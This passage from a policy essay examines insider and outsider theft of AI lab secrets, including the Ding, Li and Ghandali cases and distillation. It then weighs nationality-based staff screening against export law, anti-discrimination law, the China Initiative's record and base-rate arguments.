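Trent Kannegieter questioned the urgency in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), arguing that Aschenbrenner's claims that human-level AI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has advanced very quickly since then, which weakens this objection. The objection also never applied to ordinary commercial theft, which costs a company money regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

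A stronger objection is that secrecy slows research. Aschenbrenner answers that the country would do better to keep all the benefit of research at 90 per cent of full speed than to lose its whole lead to theft. This assumes that rivals get everything without the extra security measures and nothing with them. Real cases fall between the two, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks. The experts they consulted agreed on the basic measures but disagreed about the expensive ones. Several from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar defences were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

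Strict security could also hide a lab's work from people with good reason to examine it. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, security level 4 includes reviews of what staff publish, limits on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships, and level 5 adds on-site living quarters. An employee under these rules might find it harder to warn outsiders about a dangerous model. The report includes whistleblower protection from level 2, which partly addresses this concern but does not help outside researchers who rely on published methods. The report leaves open whether sharing such methods does society more good than harm.

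Very little of this dispute concerns how Google could have caught Ding. The company could have searched his activity history before closing the December inquiry, or checked where he was, without burdening its researchers at all.

### Two other insider cases

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to components across all of xAI's technology, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. The company alleged that he uploaded confidential data to personal storage three days before resigning to join OpenAI. If so, xAI went to court about five weeks after the upload, much faster than Google caught Ding. But xAI had given Li far broader access than Google gave Ding. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil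 Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) described the alleged haul as the company's "entire code base".

A judge temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again on 15 June, this time without allowing xAI to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She held that asking a recruit about past work is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. Her ruling did not decide whether Li took anything.

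The order against Li weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, according to trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Because Li never started work at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that the company had used what he allegedly took. Even if he had started, tracing stolen code into a finished model would have been very difficult, since developers cannot fully explain how their models work. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, a court inferred from a rival's fast progress that it had used the trade secrets, because an expert thought it impossible to develop the technology independently in ten weeks. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI labs because they all release new capabilities quickly.

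The second case also involves Google. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister Soroor over secrets from Google and other technology companies. Prosecutors say the defendants moved some of the information to Iran. The documents concerned phone processors, including their security and cryptography, and have no direct connection to AI models. *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, lists charges of conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction, but no count of economic espionage. Courthouse News reported that Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March and that a judge released all three on bond.

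If the allegations are true, Google did better with Samaneh Ghandali than with Ding, but cutting off her account could not recover what she had already copied. Its systems detected her transfers in August 2023, three months after Ding's large uploads ended, and the company revoked her access, which stopped further copying. She then signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information outside Google. Prosecutors say this was false, and that she and Khosravi went on opening Google's secrets on their own devices for months. Google accepted a signed assurance from Ding four months after it received hers.

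### Theft without an insider

Outsiders can steal from AI companies too. Hackers recently attacked software that the industry relies on, took private data that may be worth billions of dollars, and installed backdoors on developers' computers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*. Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea.

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without a break-in, by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Next Web reported that the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September 2026, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*,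 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation (training a model on another model's answers) the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, labs can do more to protect the abilities of their finished models by watching for suspicious customers than by watching their own engineers. But distillation would not have given Ding what he copied, because a model's answers do not contain the designs of the chips and networks that run it.

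## Whether AI labs should screen staff by nationality

Google could have caught Ding from his conduct alone. But he was a Chinese national, and some people worried about theft from AI labs consider foreign staff a risk regardless of their conduct. The debate over that view is often confused because "screening" can mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of screening

| Measure | What it depends on | Likely effect in Ding's case |
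|---|---|---|
| Background checks on all staff | Criminal record, education, past employers | Probably none: he had an ordinary career in chip design when Google hired him, three years before the first upload |
| Checks triggered by behaviour or access | What employees do and how sensitive their work is | Could have exposed the uploads, the second job and the false badge records |
| Limits by nationality | Citizenship or immigration status | A citizens-only rule would have kept him out; a rule that admitted permanent residents would not, once he had a green card |
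| Government security clearances | Citizenship, an official investigation and a duty to report foreign contacts and travel | Would have excluded him as a non-citizen, barring a rare exception |

The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI, among others, were vetting staff and recruits more closely because of Chinese espionage. The RAND report on protecting know-how, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, instead favours software that spots unusual behaviour and separate compartments for projects.

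Aschenbrenner wanted security clearances for researchers at the leading labs. Anthropic asked the White House in March 2025 to speed up clearances for people in the industry, but mainly so that labs and intelligence agencies could share threat information. This is much less than requiring a clearance for the job. The Pentagon has also cleared Anthropic as a company to support classified work at Top Secret level, after 18 months of vetting, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A company clearance does not mean that every employee holds one.

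Congress restricts entry to the US nuclear weapons laboratories by citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but no such law covers AI labs. The Pentagon came close to asking for a similar approach in March 2026, when it told a court that Anthropic's foreign workers were a security risk.

### What the law requires and forbids

Export law already distinguishes between employees by nationality. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country, and may need a licence from the Commerce Department. The department goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in China who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum.

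The Wire China reported that Ding was in the final stages of getting a green card in 2020, about a year after he joined Google. The date he received it is not public. If he had it by May 2022, when the uploads began, he was a permanent resident and Google needed no licence to show him any of the documents. Before he had the green card, Google might have needed a licence, depending on whether the technology was on the government's control list.

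The rule also leaves out some AI technology. When the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements. But anyone who actually sends controlled technology to China may need a licence, including green card holders. Prosecutors did not charge Ding with an export offence.

Two other laws limit what a lab can do on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by national origin in hiring or in how they treat employees. A lab that turned away Chinese-born engineers, or monitored them more closely because of where they were born, would probably break this law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent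 residents, but not permanent residents who wait too long to apply for citizenship once they qualify. This rule doesn't protect workers on temporary visas, but Title VII still does, so a lab that accepted visa holders from everywhere except China would be taking a serious legal risk.

Employers may still require citizenship where a law, regulation or government contract demands it, and Title VII allows them to reject people who cannot get a security clearance that the job legally requires. Export controls give employers much weaker grounds for excluding non-citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents. An AI lab could therefore adopt a citizens-only policy only if the government required it, and Google could not lawfully have adopted such a policy on its own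 to keep out a recent green-card holder.

### The argument for treating nationality as a risk

Supporters of stricter screening point first to the power a state has over its own citizens. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives who still live there. An engineer could be honest when hired and face a demand years later, which no ordinary background check would predict. This risk does differ between employees, but it depends more on family and contacts in China than on citizenship. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to coerce than a Chinese citizen with no close family there. Nothing in the evidence against Ding suggests that he was coerced, and he sought out Chinese employers, and later state partners, himself.

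Talent programmes rely on rewards rather than coercion. The rewards can include a salary, research funds and laboratory space, according to *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. These programmes have also recruited people with no Chinese background. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in the United States, was in one, and a jury convicted him in 2021 of lying to the government about it.

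If Amodei is right that a few lines of code can be worth $100 million, a lab could justify considerable cost and inconvenience to prevent one theft. The Justice Department has also said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege a benefit to the Chinese state. That figure covers only the cases prosecutors chose to bring, and Chhabria doubted that they would have brought Ding's if it had involved another country. Even if the figure held for all thefts, it would show where stolen secrets tend to go, and the chance that any particular Chinese employee is a thief could still be tiny.

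### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In a March 2026 court filing, the Pentagon said Anthropic's foreign workforce posed security risks, according to an Axios report quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary on the case. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk that month, after Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

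The filing acknowledged that other big AI companies also employ foreigners, but argued that their leaders' assurances and "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior" reduced the risk, unlike at Anthropic. By this reasoning, the same engineer would be a danger at one company and acceptable at another, depending on its management's relationship with the Pentagon. Thiyagu Ramasamy replied for Anthropic in a sworn statement that the company was not unique in employing foreign staff and that it took extensive precautions.

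The argument seems to have made little difference in court. Judge Rita Lin did not mention it when she ruled for Anthropic in March, according to the same commentary. She ruled for the company again in August and wrote that the government still relied on only one factor specific to Anthropic, "trust". In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under another law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), mainly because the restrictions built into Claude and a dispute over its use in a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

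### Who does the research

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the Pentagon's argument "playing with fire". He estimated that foreign nationals make up 50 to 65 per cent of research teams at the leading companies. If AI labs could hire only US citizens, he wrote, "we would destroy all our frontier companies in an instant" and scatter their researchers among America's rivals.

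Hammond compared such a rule to the arms-export regulations, which he said restrict many defence companies to hiring citizens. But those regulations treat permanent residents and refugees as US persons. A rule modelled on them would exclude fewer people from the labs than he feared, and would have kept Ding out only until he got his green card.

The best data on Chinese researchers come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute first published in 2020. It took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and traced the education and careers of their 675 authors. Of the authors working at US institutions, 27 per cent took their first degree in China and 31 per cent in the United States. Hammond cited a later figure of roughly 40 per cent for Chinese-origin researchers. None of these figures measures citizenship. Someone who studied in Beijing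 may since have become American, and someone who left China as a child is not counted as Chinese-origin.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 people in the sample who had a Chinese first degree and were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at seven large technology companies, including Google. The group is small and leaves out anyone who arrived after 2019, but the retention is striking given the visa restrictions, border searches and pandemic of those years.

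The few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, now one of the country's leading labs. Supporters of restrictions could say that America trained a competitor, but opponents could answer that a researcher of his ability is worth more to China than a folder of Google's documents, and that the sensible policy is to give such people reasons to stay. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued similarly during the Anthropic dispute that every great researcher working in America is one not working for another country.

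Recruitment looks more fragile than retention. By NeurIPS 2022, Chinese-origin researchers were nearly half of the authors sampled, up from 29 per cent, while US institutions' share of authors had fallen from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more of the best Chinese researchers are starting their careers at home. Simon (2026) argues in a Quincy Institute brief that Washington concentrates on what China gains from educational exchange and neglects what the United States gains. Better opportunities in China explain part of the shift, so American policy is not the only cause. But those opportunities also mean that Chinese applicants now have good alternatives if US labs make them feel like suspects.

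### What the China Initiative did

The United States has already tried a programme focused on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The department later extended it to academics who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. MIT Technology Review reviewed 77 of the initiative's cases in December 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the law on trade-secret theft and economic espionage, and nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

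The prosecution of Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, shows how a suspicion of espionage could turn into a fraud case. An FBI agent began investigating Hu after receiving information that he belonged to a Chinese talent programme. Hu denied it in an interview in April 2018, and the agent believed him but continued the investigation until at least late 2019. Prosecutors then charged Hu with fraud and making false statements, alleging that he had hidden a post at Beijing University of Technology while working on grants from NASA, which may not fund joint work with Chinese universities.

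Hu did have a contract with the Beijing university, at about $4,700 a month, and answered "no" when his employer's forms asked about outside jobs. But his annual reports listed publications that named both universities, and the agent admitted that he had not read all of those reports. A judge acquitted Hu on all six counts in September 2021, after a jury had failed to agree. In *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee wrote that the suspicions of economic espionage were "ultimately deemed unfounded".

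The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no evidence of bias in the prosecutors' decisions but accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception.

Xie, Lin and colleagues measured that perception in *Caught in the Crossfire* (PNAS, 2023). Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to respond. There was also no earlier survey for comparison, so the figures cannot show how much of the fear the initiative caused.

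The same paper found from publication records that the number of Chinese-descent scientists leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a faster increase after 2018. The pandemic and the growth of Chinese universities must account for some of that. The AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study mostly stayed during the same period, perhaps because American companies could offer them far more money and computing power than universities can offer scientists in fields such as chemistry.

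Some in Congress want the programme back. The House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 in September 2024 to create a similar "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the bill did not pass the Senate. House appropriators pushed for the idea again in 2025.

### Thieves a nationality check would miss

Screening only Chinese nationals would not have covered Anthony Levandowski, a Belgian-born engineer on Google's self-driving car project who pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020. He had downloaded thousands of the project's files before he left to start a company that Uber bought.

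Screening by citizenship would miss Americans who work for China. In September 2026 a judge sentenced Thomas Weir Pauken II, a US citizen who had lived and worked in China, to two years in prison for acting as a foreign government's agent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026). His crime was not theft of trade secrets, but it shows that China's recruits include US citizens. The screen would also miss immigrants who had naturalised. *‘Lack of moral character’* (Razdan, 2026) reported that a couple convicted of stealing trade secrets for China had lost their US citizenship. A lab could catch naturalised citizens by checking birthplace, but that is the plainest form of national-origin discrimination.

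### Why accurate screens still flag mostly innocent people

When thieves are rare, even a good screen can flag far more innocent people than thieves. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of them thieves, and its screen catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The screen would flag four thieves and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a thief.

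Nationality would probably be a worse screen than this one. Suppose 2,000 of the invented company's staff are Chinese nationals and, to be generous, that four of the five thieves are among them. Flagging all 2,000 would catch the same four thieves along with 1,996 innocent people, so one in every 500 people flagged would be a thief.

Ding's conduct offered much narrower grounds for suspicion than his nationality. He copied hundreds of files to a personal account, held a second job and travelled to China while someone else used his badge to open doors in California. After resigning, he tried to open internal documents he had no permission to see. A French or American engineer who did these things would have looked just as suspicious.

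Behavioural checks also produce false alarms. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, The Wire China reported, and Ding regularly pasted text into notes, which removed the labels that one monitoring tool relied on. His intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google told them to return to the office. A borrowed badge therefore proved little by itself, though one combined with a laptop in China was far more unusual.

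A defender of screening can fairly reply that nobody would fire the 500 innocent employees, because the screen is only a first step, as it often is in medicine. If a second check of the 504 flagged employees caught three-quarters of the thieves and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would leave a manageable list of three thieves and five innocent people.

The reply is sound if the first step narrows the field a great deal and does little harm to the people it flags by mistake. Screening by nationality does neither well. It flags the same large group every time, whatever its members do, and they will know they have been flagged. Counting the files that employees sent to personal accounts could have put Ding on a short list in May 2022. Screening by nationality would have flagged him from his first day at Google, but with nothing to distinguish him from his Chinese colleagues.
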